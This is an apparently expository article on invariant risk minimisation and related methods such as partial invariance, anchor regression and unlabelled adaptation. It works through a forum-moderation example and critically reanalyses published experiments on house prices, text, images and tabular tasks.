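*Full* IRM also has a problem when an invariant predictor's loss varies between environments. The loss can vary because the constraint fixes the expected label at each feature value, but not how often values where the label is hard to predict occur. In an example by Kamath and colleagues, one predictor has a loss of 0.47 everywhere and another has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the environment. If $\theta$ is negative in training, IRM selects the second predictor, which is worse wherever $\theta$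 is positive. Checking the largest loss across environments as well as the average can reveal this, if some training environments have positive $\theta$.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Environment scores near 0 and 1 on the raw input but moderate on the representation | Many small differences between inputs | Test the mechanism in the shared region |
| Environment scores near 0 and 1 on the representation too | Low overlap | Leave out one environment at a time |
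| Separate models clearly beat pooled ERM | Mechanism shift | Find the causes with large interaction terms |
| No interaction found, but a wide confidence interval | Too little shared data | Collect labels in the shared region |
| The features used change when one environment is left out | Too few environments | Add environments and retrain |
| Penalty near zero, but average labels differ at the same prediction | IRMv1's narrow test | Try several starting points and values of $\lambda$ |
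| Loss equal to that of a constant prediction | Collapse | Lower $\lambda$ or change the optimiser |

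## Grouping environments and enforcing invariance within each group

Suppose a moderator has training data from four forums, and the slur is friendly in two and abusive in the other two. IRM on all four forums drops the slur as a feature. On only the two forums where the slur is friendly, IRM keeps it, and can still drop the angry replies if their link to toxicity differs between those two forums. Choraria and colleagues proposed enforcing invariance within groups of environments in a 2021 workshop paper, under the name *partial invariance* (P-IRM), and developed the idea in 2023.

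In the three-feature model where $x_2$ changes sign, IRM on the environments with $c = 1$ returns $x_1 + x_2$, with an error of 1 instead of 2. It drops the spurious $x_3$ only if the noise variance $\sigma^2$ takes at least two values within the group. If the group has only one environment, IRM can't rule out $x_3$, and least squares returns $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$, whose error rises from 0.5 to 4.5 if $x_3$ changes sign. A useful group therefore contains environments that share a mechanism but differ in other ways.

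### Selecting a group

The 2023 version of the procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a reference environment that resembles the one where the model will be used.
2. Choose a distance between environments.
3. Form a group $G$ of training environments that are, on average, closer to the reference than the training environments as a whole.
4. Train with the invariance constraint on that group.

If the distances differ at all, leaving out only the most distant environment satisfies the third step, so the user still has to decide how small the group should be.

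The 2021 version divides the environments into groups and trains one model per group. The system must then assign each new input to a group before labelling it, and Choraria and colleagues wrote at the time that it was unclear how to choose the groups or infer group membership.

P-IRM also has a different goal from IRM. It no longer minimises the worst error over all possible environments. For a cause $x_i$ of interest, the 2023 paper considers the average risk over environments in which that cause has the same weight as in the reference:

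$$R^{cond}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{e:\ w_i^e = w_i^{ref}}\left[R^e(f)\right]$$

A model with a low conditional risk may do badly in an environment with a different weight, so P-IRM suits users who know something about where they will deploy the model.

In the theory, the distance is the number of causes whose weights differ between two environments. Like the exact IRM constraint, it does not depend on how large the differences are. Choraria and colleagues concede that nobody can measure this distance precisely on real data, so they instead use contextual information, such as the number of years between two datasets or the number of images two collections share.

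Such stand-ins mostly compare inputs, so a distance based on vocabulary could group together two forums that disagree about the slur. When labels are available, the interaction coefficients from the previous section measure such disagreement more directly, if the forums share enough inputs to estimate them.

Trying every possible group is rarely practical, because ten training environments already give 1,013 groups of two or more, and each additional environment roughly doubles that number.

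### Training on the group alone or on all the data

A small group has less data, which matters for large models. Choraria and colleagues therefore define two variants of P-IRM through one objective:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_1} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_2$$

*Partitioning* sets both $\mathcal{E}_1$ and $\mathcal{E}_2$ to the group $G$, so the model never uses the other environments. *Conditioning* sets $\mathcal{E}_1$ to all training environments and $\mathcal{E}_2$ to $G$, so the model learns from all the data, but the constraint applies only within the group.

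Conditioning can lose the cause that the group was meant to preserve. Suppose the causes $x_1$ and $x_2$ have unit variances, half of the training environments have $c = 1$ and half have $c = -1$, and the group consists of those with $c = 1$. Within the group, both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1$ alone satisfy the constraint. Conditioning chooses between them by their loss over *all* environments, which averages 3 for $x_1 + x_2$ and 2 for $x_1$. No other linear predictor that satisfies the constraint does better than $x_1$. Conditioning therefore returns $x_1$, the same predictor as IRM, while partitioning returns $x_1 + x_2$.

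If three quarters of the environments have $c = 1$, conditioning returns about $1.21\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$. Its errors are 1.29 in the group and 3.29 elsewhere, slightly worse than the 1.25 and 3.25 from ordinary least squares on the two causes. In this model, conditioning can be worth using only to exclude $x_3$ or when the group alone has too little data.

### Twenty-four Gaussian environments

The 2021 experiment varies the number of groups. Two classes of points start at 1 and 2 and shift by $\delta$ from one environment to the next. There are 24 environments, and both $\delta$ and the spread $\sigma$ of the points are either 0.1 or 1. Choraria and colleagues divide the environments into 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 or 24 groups of consecutive environments, and fit one threshold per group with an IRMv1 penalty weight of 10. They report the average classification error and its variance across environments,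 and treat the variance as a measure of unfairness.

The paper describes $\delta$ and $\sigma$ as controlling overlap, but normal distributions always share their full support. What changes is the relation between label and input. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the log-odds that a point $x$ in environment $i$ belongs to the upper class are

$$\frac{x - 1.5 - i\delta}{\sigma^2}$$

At a fixed $x$, the log-odds fall by $\delta/\sigma^2$ from one environment to the next. For $\delta = \sigma = 0.1$, which the paper classifies as high overlap, the drop is 10. So a point with a 99.3% chance of being in the upper class in one environment can have a 0.7% chance in the next.

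No threshold is optimal in all the environments unless it is infinite, in which case every point gets the same label. The table gives average errors calculated from the model for $\delta = \sigma = 0.1$. The last column assumes that the penalty uses the slope of the error with respect to the threshold.

| Groups | Environments per group | Best pooled threshold in each group | Minimum of IRMv1 in each group |
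|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 12 | 8.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.9% | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 4 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

With large groups, the penalty pushes the threshold past all the data. The errors are then equal across environments, but the classifier is useless. This fits the paper's observation that IRM favours equal errors over low ones here. Smaller groups solve the problem, but ordinary training within each group does at least as well in every row. The experiment contains no spurious feature for the penalty to remove.

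That comparison is easy to miss because the paper labels its 24-group result "ERM". With 24 groups, each environment has its own model, whereas ERM normally means one model for the pooled data.

There is less to gain in the other settings. For $\delta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the paper reports that grouping lowers the error but slightly reduces equality. But the classes overlap so much that 24 separate thresholds still have an error of 31%, compared with 34% for a single pooled threshold. For $\delta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the paper reports that grouping can reduce both the average error and its variance. This is true of 24 separate thresholds, which make almost no errors. With two environments per group, however, no threshold can have an average error below 25%, because the upper class of one environment lies exactly where the lower class of the other does.

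A user could also compromise by lowering $\lambda$. Choraria and colleagues tested this for $\delta = \sigma = 0.1$ and found that IRM could reach similar combinations of error and variance, but they object that a lower $\lambda$ gives up invariance altogether. In the three-feature model, a weak penalty would readmit both the useful $x_2$ and the spurious $x_3$, whereas grouping by $c$ readmits only $x_2$. This is a strong argument for P-IRM, though the Gaussian experiment cannot test it.

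### The chance of finding a good group

The 2023 paper examines how often environments grouped by a distance of this kind agree on the cause of interest. Its model has $n$ independent causes. The first has the same weight in every environment. In each environment, the weight of every other cause $j$ is an independent, uniform draw from a finite set $A_j$. An environment joins the group if at most $m$ of its weights differ from those of the reference environment.

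Let $k$ be the size of the set for the cause of interest, $x_i$, and suppose that the sets for all the other varying causes have more than $\alpha k$ members, for some $\alpha > 1$. Theorem 1 of Choraria and colleagues then states that, if $m < (n-2)/2$, IRM on the group recovers the reference weight of $x_i$ with probability at least

$$\left(\frac{p}{p+1}\right)^{|G|}, \qquad p \ge \frac{(n-1-m)\,\alpha}{m}$$

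The proof compares two ways for an environment to qualify. Either $x_i$ keeps its weight and at most $m$ other weights change, or $x_i$ changes weight and at most $m-1$ others change. The second is less likely when the other weights change often, because it allows one fewer of them to change and each is then unlikely to stay the same.

With 12 causes, a maximum distance of 2 and $\alpha = 2$, the bound on $p$ is $9 \times 2 / 2 = 9$. Each environment in the group then shares the weight with probability at least 0.9, so all environments in a group of five share it with probability at least $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. If $x_i$ has two possible weights and each of the other ten varying causes has five, the exact probability is 0.95 for each environment and about 0.77 for all five.

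This is the probability that the group agrees on $x_i$. For the group's predictor to be right, IRM must also drop the other ten varying causes. To guarantee this, the theorem assumes that in some training environment, $x_i$ has its reference weight and the other ten all have weight zero. The proof applies Lemma 1, the result that IRM drops varying causes, within the group, so this environment must be in the group. But it can be within distance 2 of the reference only if at least eight of those ten weights are also zero in the reference.

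Without such an environment, IRM keeps too many causes when applied to a group of five environments. The four environments besides the reference each differ from it in at most two weights, so at most eight of the ten other causes vary within the group. IRM keeps the remaining two or more at their reference weights. In a new environment, each of those weights is correct only one time in five.

### How many environments the theory requires

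Theorem 2 covers the case where the learner observes $d$ mixed inputs instead of the causes themselves. It applies Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee within the group, so the group *itself* needs more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different environments, where $r$ is the rank of the representation. To obtain them with probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the total number of training environments must exceed

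$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(d - r + \frac{d}{r}\right)\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{k\sqrt{2(n-2)}}\exp\left(-(n-2)\,D\!\left(\frac{m}{n-2}\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{\alpha k}\right)\right)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips with the given probabilities, which measures how different their distributions are. The number $\gamma$ should be a lower bound on the chance that a random environment qualifies for the group.

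The formula for $\gamma$ appears to contain an error. The distance counts the weights that change, and a draw from a set of size $\alpha k$ changes a weight with probability $1 - 1/(\alpha k)$. The proof of Theorem 1 uses that probability, but the formula contains $1/(\alpha k)$, the probability that a weight stays the same.

In the example with 12 causes, a random environment qualifies with probability 0.000041. With the actual set size of 5 in place of $\alpha k$, the printed formula gives 0.11, which is far too high for a lower bound. The corrected formula, which uses the probability of a change, gives 0.000027, which is valid. For $d = 12$, $r = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the printed version requires about 430 training environments and the corrected one about 1.8 million.

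The success bound in Theorem 1 also falls as the group grows, while Theorem 2 requires a group of at least 17 environments in this example. At that size, the bound is $0.9^{17}$, or about 17%.

Choraria and colleagues call the required number of environments infeasible, but expect P-IRM to work with far fewer because IRM often needs only two. Real environments are also not independent draws. House prices in the 1950s and 1960s probably depend on much the same things, so a group of neighbouring decades is easier to find than the model implies. The theorems explain why closeness helps, but they don't give a realistic estimate of how many environments a user needs.

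The paper also concedes that ERM should beat both IRM and P-IRM when the causes are known, as they are in the model for Theorem 1. The case for P-IRM depends on data from which a model could learn spurious features as well.

### The cost of a wrong group

Even a good group is of little use if the new environment belongs to a different one. If $c$ is 1 or $-1$ and all variances are 1, the model for $c = 1$ has an error of 1 on a forum of its own kind and 5 on the other kind. IRM's predictor $x_1$ has an error of 2 on either. If a share $q$ of new forums goes to the wrong group, grouping has the lower average error only when

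$$(1 - q) \cdot 1 + q \cdot 5 < 2$$

which means that fewer than a quarter of the assignments may be wrong.

Shrinking the coefficient on $x_2$ towards zero reduces the average error. The best coefficient is $\pm(1 - 2q)$, with the sign of the assigned group, which gives an average error of $2 - (1-2q)^2$. At $q = 0.25$, this is 1.75 instead of 2. The shrunken predictor has a lower average error than $x_1$ whenever the group assignments are better than guessing.

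The harm from wrong group assignments depends largely on whether the mechanisms differ in direction or only in degree. Suppose $c$ is 1 in half of the forums and 3 in the other half, so the slur is abusive everywhere. Applying the wrong group's model again gives an error of 5. IRM, which uses only $x_1$, has errors of 2 and 10 in the two halves, an average of 6, so grouping has a lower average error here even if *every* assignment is wrong.

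Mistakes in forming the training group do less harm than assigning a deployment environment to the wrong group. If an environment with $c = -1$ ends up in a group with $c = 1$, the invariance constraint applies to both mechanisms, so IRM returns $x_1$. The user loses the benefit of grouping but does no worse than with IRM on all the data.

### House prices and scientific papers

Choraria and colleagues tested P-IRM on several real datasets, including one of house prices. This dataset contains homes built between 1910 and 2010, with 32 numerical features, and each decade of construction is an environment. They trained linear models on the six decades before 1970 and tested them on the four decades after. The P-IRM group consists of the training decades from 1930 to 1970. Price has unit variance, so predicting the average price for every house would give a squared error of about 1 over the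 whole dataset.

Two further tests use the language model BERT on text. In the first, the model sorts scientific terms from SciERC, a collection of computer science publications, into six categories such as "task" and "method". It trains on publications from 1980 to 2009 and is tested on those from 2010 to 2016. In the second, the model predicts whether a paper appeared at AAAI or ICML, two AI conferences. It trains on data from 2006 to 2017 and is tested on data from 2018 to 2020.

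The table gives squared errors for the houses and accuracies for the text, with the reported spread in brackets. The house results are averages over five random seeds, and the text results are averages over three.

| Task and group | ERM, all data | ERM, group only | IRM, all data | P-IRM, partitioned | P-IRM, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, average error | 0.475 (0.000) | 0.431 (0.000) | 0.522 (0.015) | 0.427 (0.009) | 0.490 (0.014) |
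| Houses, worst decade | 1.037 (0.000) | 0.963 (0.000) | 1.129 (0.038) | 0.873 (0.024) | 1.035 (0.034) |
| SciERC, 1990–2009 | 0.800 (0.012) | 0.804 (0.020) | 0.795 (0.005) | 0.795 (0.017) | 0.812 (0.008) |
| SciERC, 2000–2009 | 0.800 (0.012) | 0.804 (0.016) | 0.795 (0.005) | 0.807 (0.005) | 0.807 (0.015) |
| Conferences, 2012–2017 | 0.862 (0.008) | 0.875 (0.014) | 0.846 (0.013) | 0.882 (0.016) | 0.853 (0.010) |

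On the housing data, partitioning lowers the average error from IRM's 0.522 to 0.427. But ordinary regression on the same four decades, with no invariance penalty, has an error of 0.431, so most of the average gain comes from discarding the houses built before 1930.

The worst-decade results are more favourable to P-IRM, which has an error of 0.873, compared with 0.963 for ERM on the same decades. The difference is nearly four times P-IRM's spread. An invariance penalty should protect against bad environments, so this is the best evidence in the paper that the penalty itself is useful.

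The spreads reflect only the randomness of training, so they don't show how much the results would vary on other houses. ERM's spread is zero because linear regression has a single solution. The paper's appendix reports that some starting decades work better than others. If Choraria and colleagues chose 1930 based on that comparison, the results for the later decades are somewhat optimistic for both ERM and P-IRM.

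The conditioned variant does worse on the houses than ERM trained on all the data. This is consistent with the calculation above, where conditioning gave the group's mechanism too little influence. Choraria and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of data, since a linear model with 32 coefficients benefits little from the extra houses.

The text results are weaker. The best SciERC accuracy, from the conditioned variant, is 1.2 percentage points above that of ERM trained on all the data. With three seeds and spreads of about one point, chance could easily produce this difference. On the conference task, partitioned P-IRM beats IRM by 3.6 points, but ERM trained on the recent papers beats IRM by 2.9 points without a penalty.

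These results make ERM on the selected group an essential baseline. Yoshida and Slavakis point out that variants of IRMv1 often do no better than well-tuned ERM, so a comparison with IRM alone is too weak a test.

### Photographs of cats and dogs

For images, the paper uses MetaShift, a dataset in which each photograph is tagged with its context, such as "dog on a shelf". Two contexts are similar if they share many photographs. Choraria and colleagues use these similarities to calculate a position for each context, then measure the distance $d$ between the dogs in the training data and the test context, dogs on shelves. They repeat the experiment for four distances.

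IRM trains on two environments. P-IRM takes the one closer to the test context, splits it in two, and optionally adds 10% of the other environment's images. The table gives accuracies over three seeds.

| Distance $d$ | ERM, all data | ERM, group only | IRM, all data | P-IRM, group only | P-IRM, 10% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.777 (0.078) | 0.823 (0.045) | 0.757 (0.231) | 0.960 (0.050) | 0.710 (0.107) |
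| 0.54 | 0.560 (0.179) | 0.790 (0.086) | 0.477 (0.172) | 0.817 (0.045) | 0.813 (0.147) |
| 0.81 | 0.493 (0.119) | 0.387 (0.074) | 0.757 (0.110) | 0.487 (0.083) | 0.727 (0.087) |
| 0.92 | 0.667 (0.114) | 0.663 (0.192) | 0.687 (0.309) | 0.650 (0.142) | 0.690 (0.184) |
| Average | 0.624 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.729 | 0.735 |

Choraria and colleagues conclude that partitioning tends to help, especially when the training data are far from the test data. The averages support the claim that it helps, but the results at individual distances don't show that it helps more when the data are far apart. P-IRM on the group alone beats IRM by 20 and 34 points at the two shorter distances, but trails it by 27 points at $d = 0.81$ and 4 at $d = 0.92$. With 10% added, its average advantage over IRM comes entirely from $d = 0.54$. Over the other three distances, it averages 0.709, compared with 0.734 for IRM.

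The spreads are also very large. IRM's accuracy has a spread of 31 points at $d = 0.92$, so three seeds are too few to rank the methods there. The image models used a penalty weight of 10, whereas the paper gives 100 or 1,000 for its experiments in general, so they are mild versions of both methods.

In a related test, the contexts stay the same and only their proportions change. Cats outdoors and dogs indoors are rare in training but common in the test. When they make up 12% of the training images, the best P-IRM model has a worst-group accuracy of 0.604, compared with 0.336 for IRM and 0.722 for ERM. When they make up 1%, the three methods are within two points of each other. Choraria and colleagues advise using IRM or ERM when partitioning would leave too little data.

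### Letting an algorithm find the groups

The evidence for P-IRM comes mainly from its inventors. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a related experiment on house prices in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*. Their method infers environments from the year of construction and gives more weight to difficult examples within each. Its squared error was 0.408 with the correct years and 0.512 with shuffled years, which suggests that the year is useful for grouping. On census data, corrupting the grouping information made almost no difference. They use a different predictor and do not test P-IRM, so their errors are not comparable with those above.

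Many methods infer environments, but most have the opposite aim from P-IRM. One is environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which assigns examples to environments before invariant training begins (*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, 2023). Another, ZIN, learns how much each example belongs to each of several basic environments (*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2025). Le, Seifert and Schlötterer infer environments from the features of a trained ERM model and report preliminary results on Colored MNIST (*Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, 2025).

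These methods look for environments across which a feature's relationship to the label changes, because such changes expose spurious features. *TIF* (2025), which applies invariant learning to Android malware that changes over time, states that a good split should expose unstable information so that the model can ignore it. On the forum data, such a split could separate friendly uses of the slur from abusive ones, and IRM would then discard the slur. P-IRM needs groups within which the slur's relationship to the label is stable. Within each group, it then needs environments across which the angry replies' relationship to the label changes. Inferring environments could help with the second task, but it would work against the first if a user mistook the inferred environments for P-IRM's groups.

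In *Clustered Invariant Risk Minimization*, Murata, Nitanda and Suzuki (2025) assume that the environments form $K$ unknown clusters. Their method finds the clusters and the invariant features together, and fits a separate regression or classifier for each cluster on the same features. The three-feature model has this structure, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the shared features and a different sign on $x_2$ in each cluster. Every cluster contributes data to learning the shared features, whereas partitioning learns features separately in each group.

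According to their analysis, the number of training environments needed grows in proportion to $d_{sp} + K^2$, where $d_{sp}$ is the number of spurious dimensions. This requirement is much milder than Theorem 2's because it doesn't depend on random environments happening to resemble a reference, but it is still demanding for a project with only two forums.

All these approaches leave the user to decide which group's model a new environment should get. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) uses "partial invariance" for a different approach, which adapts the predictor with unlabelled data from the new environment. If a few labelled examples are available, it is simpler to run each group's model on them and keep the one with the lower error. In the model with $c = 1$ or $c = -1$, using ten labelled examples leads to the wrong group less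 than 2% of the time, far below the 25% at which grouping stops helping. In a real forum, most comments don't contain the slur and don't help to identify the group, so the moderator should label ten that do.

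## Keeping features whose relation to the label varies

Grouping environments helps only if someone can tell which group a new forum belongs to. Otherwise, a user may still want to keep the slur as a feature with a smaller weight, whereas IRM drops it. The right weight depends on how common each meaning of the word is and how large an error the user can accept in forums where the model's predictions rely on the wrong meaning.

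### Average error against worst-case error

In the earlier example with two causes, $y = x_1 + c\,x_2$ plus noise, and all variances equal 1. The predictor $x_1 + a\,x_2$ has a mean squared error of $1 + (c-a)^2$. Suppose $c = 1$ in 90% of the environments where the model will run and $c = -1$ in the other 10%.

| Weight $a$ on $x_2$ | Error at $c = 1$ | Error at $c = -1$ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
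| 0 (IRM) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.64 | 2.44 | 1.72 |
| 0.4 | 1.36 | 2.96 | 1.52 |
| 0.6 | 1.16 | 3.56 | 1.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 4.24 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.40 |

A weight of 0.8 gives the lowest average error, 1.36 compared with 2 for IRM, but its error is 4.24 where $c = -1$. Intermediate weights are often a better compromise. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.4 achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in average error and adds less than half as much to the worst-case error as raising it to 0.8.

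The 90% is a forecast and may be wrong. A positive weight $a$ gives a lower average error than IRM if the share of environments with $c = 1$ exceeds $(2+a)/4$, which is 70% for a weight of 0.8 and 60% for a weight of 0.4. If nine out of ten training forums have $c = 1$, and every share was equally likely beforehand, there is an 11% chance that the true share is below 70% and a 3% chance that it is below 60%. A smaller weight is therefore safer when the forecast is uncertain.

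The average also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. If most forums treat the slur as abuse, the forums with $c = -1$ are the communities that have reclaimed it. An error of 4.24 affects the same people every time they use the word, and some operators will find that unacceptable however low the average is.

### What ordinary training already does

ERM on the two causes gives a weight of 0.8 without information about which environment each comment came from, provided that the training environments mix the mechanisms in about the same proportions as the future ones.

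ERM also uses $x_3$, the angry replies. With all three features and the same 90% mixture, pooled least squares gives about $0.42\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2 + 0.58\,x_3$. Its average error is 0.58, but it rises to 5.9 if $x_3$ reverses. The best predictor that uses only the two causes has an error of 1.36, so ERM has a lower average error as long as $x_3$ reverses in fewer than about 15% of environments.

The slur and the angry replies require separate decisions, and ERM bases both on the training average. That works badly for $x_3$ if its link to the label holds in all the training forums and breaks only later. Poor overlap adds another risk, because ERM can fit a different rule to each environment's inputs, with no data to constrain its predictions for inputs that fall between environments.

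### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (2018) lets the user choose a compromise between ordinary prediction and invariance. It requires an *anchor*, a variable from outside the system that divides the training data into groups, such as time periods or experimental batches. The environment label can serve as the anchor, and the user doesn't need to know it to make predictions on new data.

For a linear predictor with coefficients $b$, let $r = y - b^\top x$ be the residual and $\bar r_e$ its mean in environment $e$. If the variables have mean zero over the pooled data, anchor regression with environments as anchors minimises

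$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r_e)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_e^{\,2}\big]$$

The first term is the error within environments, and the second is the error due to differences between their averages. At $\gamma = 1$ they add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises predictors whose predictions are too high in some environments and too low in others. If environments differ only by shifts in the averages of the variables, the solution minimises the worst error over shifts in the same directions as those in training and up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large.

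Suppose one forum is simply angrier than the other, and we leave out the slur. Then $y$ is $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_3$ is $y$ plus noise plus an offset, which is $1$ in one forum and $-1$ in the other. If both noise terms have unit variance, anchor regression gives $x_3$ a weight of $1/(2+\gamma)$ and $x_1$ a weight of $(1+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. The table shows the errors in new forums with different offsets.

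| Predictor | Weight on $x_3$ | Offset 1 | Offset 2.8 | Offset 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares ($\gamma = 1$) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.44 | 11.7 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma = 8$) | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.82 |
| $x_1$ alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The user therefore has to guess how much larger future shifts will be than past ones. This is difficult, but easier to discuss than choosing IRM's $\lambda$, which can't be interpreted this way.

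In the model with $c = 1$ or $c = -1$, anchor regression can't detect that the slur's meaning changes between forums. Both causes have mean zero in every environment, so the average residual is zero whatever weight $x_2$ gets. The penalty is therefore always zero, and the method returns the pooled regression for every $\gamma$. The penalty could change the fit if some forums were angrier on average.

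Missing overlap is less of an obstacle, because the method can compare averages even if the environments share no inputs. It relies on linearity instead. In the earlier example with $y = x^2$, that assumption made a fixed mechanism look as if it had shifted.

### Adapting without labels

A different approach is to keep unstable features and relearn their meaning in each new environment. This is the idea behind stable feature boosting, which *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) introduced. It needs unlabelled examples from the new environment and proceeds in four steps:

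1. In the labelled training environments, find features whose relation to the label is stable and train a classifier on them.
2. In the new environment, use this classifier to assign provisional labels to the unlabelled examples.
3. Learn how the unstable features relate to the provisional labels, and correct for the provisional labels' error rate.
4. Combine the stable prediction with the relearned one.

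Suppose half of the examples belong to each class, a stable feature agrees with the label 75% of the time, and an unstable one agrees 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the new environment. Even without labels in the new environment, we can count how often the two features agree with each other. If they make their errors independently, they agree $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9$, or 30%, of the time. Without the reversal, they would agree 70% of the time. A few hundred unlabelled examples are enough to distinguish these two rates, and the classifier can then use the unstable feature with its sign reversed. Its accuracy is 90%, compared with 75% for the stable feature alone and 10% for a classifier that kept the old sign.

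The correction depends on two assumptions. The stable feature must still be 75% accurate in the new environment, so a change in its relation to the label would distort the correction. The features must also be independent given the label. If both features tend to be wrong on sarcastic comments, for example, they agree more often than independence implies, and the method overestimates the unstable feature's accuracy.

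The slur violates the second assumption because it is a cause of toxicity, not an effect. In the two-cause model, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same joint distribution whether $c$ is 1 or $-1$, so no method can recover the sign of $c$ from unlabelled data on these two features, however many comments are available.

An effect of the label can supply the missing information. Let $x_3 = s\,y$ plus noise, where $s$ is 1 or $-1$ and also unknown. The covariance of $x_3$ with $x_1$ is $s$, and its covariance with $x_2$ is $sc$, so

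$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_3, x_2)}{\mathrm{Cov}(x_3, x_1)}$$

If angry replies in a forum follow both plain insults and the slur, the slur is probably abusive there. If they follow insults but are unusually rare after the slur, it is probably friendly. With 100 unlabelled comments, each covariance has a standard error of about 0.22, which is small enough to identify the signs. The spurious feature that IRM tries to remove therefore makes adaptation possible without labels. The calculation assumes that plain insults have the same effect everywhere and that replies depend on a comment's words only through its toxicity. It would fail if outsiders visited the friendly forum and replied angrily to the slur itself.

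Overlap matters here too. If plain insults in the new forum take a form that never occurred in training, the stable classifier's provisional labels may be wrong, and everything learned from them will then be wrong too.

### Reading the environment from its inputs

*Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) proposes in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), which trains a model on sequences of examples, each sequence drawn from a single environment. The model predicts each label from the current input and the earlier inputs in the sequence, but not the earlier labels. It doesn't separate stable features from unstable ones. In a new environment, it starts without context and predicts much as ERM does. As unlabelled examples arrive, its predictions should approach the best ones for that environment. Gupta and colleagues report significant improvements on new environments.

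ICRM can handle a mechanism shift if the inputs reveal which mechanism applies. Suppose the slur appears in 30% of comments on forums where it is friendly and in 10% on forums where it is abusive. A rule that classifies the word as friendly if at least 10 out of 50 comments contain it would be wrong about 4% of friendly forums and 2.5% of hostile ones. Both error rates are far below 25%, the rate at which choosing a group's model stopped being worthwhile in the last section.

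But the model has to learn the connection between frequency and meaning from the training environments, and each *forum* provides only one data point for this. With two forums, the friendly one may also have longer comments, more abbreviations and a different time zone. Any of these could serve as the signal, and thousands of comments per forum don't help to rule them out. If the forums share no inputs, the model can tell them apart perfectly, but nothing in its training leads it to apply the right rule to a third forum that resembles neither.

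ICRM also does nothing special to prevent the model from relying on $x_3$. If angry replies predict toxicity in every training environment, the model will use them in every context, because it learns to adapt only to the kinds of variation present in those environments.

Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, describe such methods in a common framework where a function turns the context into the predictor's parameters. For squared loss, linear prediction heads and fixed features, they prove that adapting parameters explicitly and routing inputs implicitly both amount to kernel ridge regression on joint features of the input and the context. For the slur, a language model's apparent grasp of local usage can therefore do the same job as a regression with an interaction between word and community, though the regression is easier to inspect. Yao and colleagues also warn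 that a pooled model of several equally large groups may describe none of them. The predictor $x_1$ is an example when equal numbers of forums have $c = 1$ and $c = -1$, since it ignores the slur, which is related to the label in every forum.

### Causal features on sixteen real tasks

The examples so far show what a user could lose by discarding features, but not how much users lose in practice. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 classification tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on some domains, or environments, and tested them on others.

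The researchers used published research and expert advice to sort the features for each task. They called a feature *causal* if it almost certainly affects the label and the reverse is hard to argue. The broader *arguably causal* set adds features that plausibly affect the label, including those the label may also influence. *Anti-causal* features are those the label affects. For a diabetes diagnosis, education and former smoking are causal, obesity is only arguably causal because insulin therapy can increase weight, and high blood pressure is anti-causal.

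The main experiment involved 42,000 models, ranging from tree ensembles to neural networks. Nastl and Hardt tuned each method in 50 trials and selected models by their accuracy on held-out data from the *training* domains. The main results were:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| All features have the best accuracy in both old and new domains, up to error bars | 16 of 16 tasks |
| Arguably causal features do at least as well as causal ones, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
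| Models with only causal features mostly predict the majority label | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy drops significantly less with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| All and arguably causal features have indistinguishable drops | 15 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improves accuracy in new domains | 5 of 5 |

On one task, predicting hospital mortality, accuracy dropped less with the causal features than with all features, but only because the model using the causal features always predicted the majority label, which can keep accuracy stable without making the model useful.

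The causal sets contained only about a sixth of the features in the median task, and 5 out of 7,491 for hospital mortality. Comparing them with all features therefore measures the loss of information as well as any gain from causality. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test because they contain about four fifths of the features in the median task. Their performance was closer to that of the full set but still no better.

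Errors in sorting the features don't seem to explain the results. Nastl and Hardt checked this by training another 468,000 models, in which they removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Some subsets did better than the full set in only one task, which was predicting whether students answer questions correctly. All of these subsets left out the skill that the question tested. This skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so dropping a cause improved prediction here, as one would expect under a mechanism shift.

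IRM and four related methods need at least two large training domains, which only eight of the tasks had. None of the five did better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features, and in three of the eight tasks IRM was indistinguishable from one of the causal selections. This could mean that IRM found a similar set of features or that it predicted poorly. IRM needs a model that learns by gradient descent, whereas the standard models included tree ensembles, which often do well on tabular data. Part of IRM's disadvantage may therefore come from the type of model it requires rather than from invariance.

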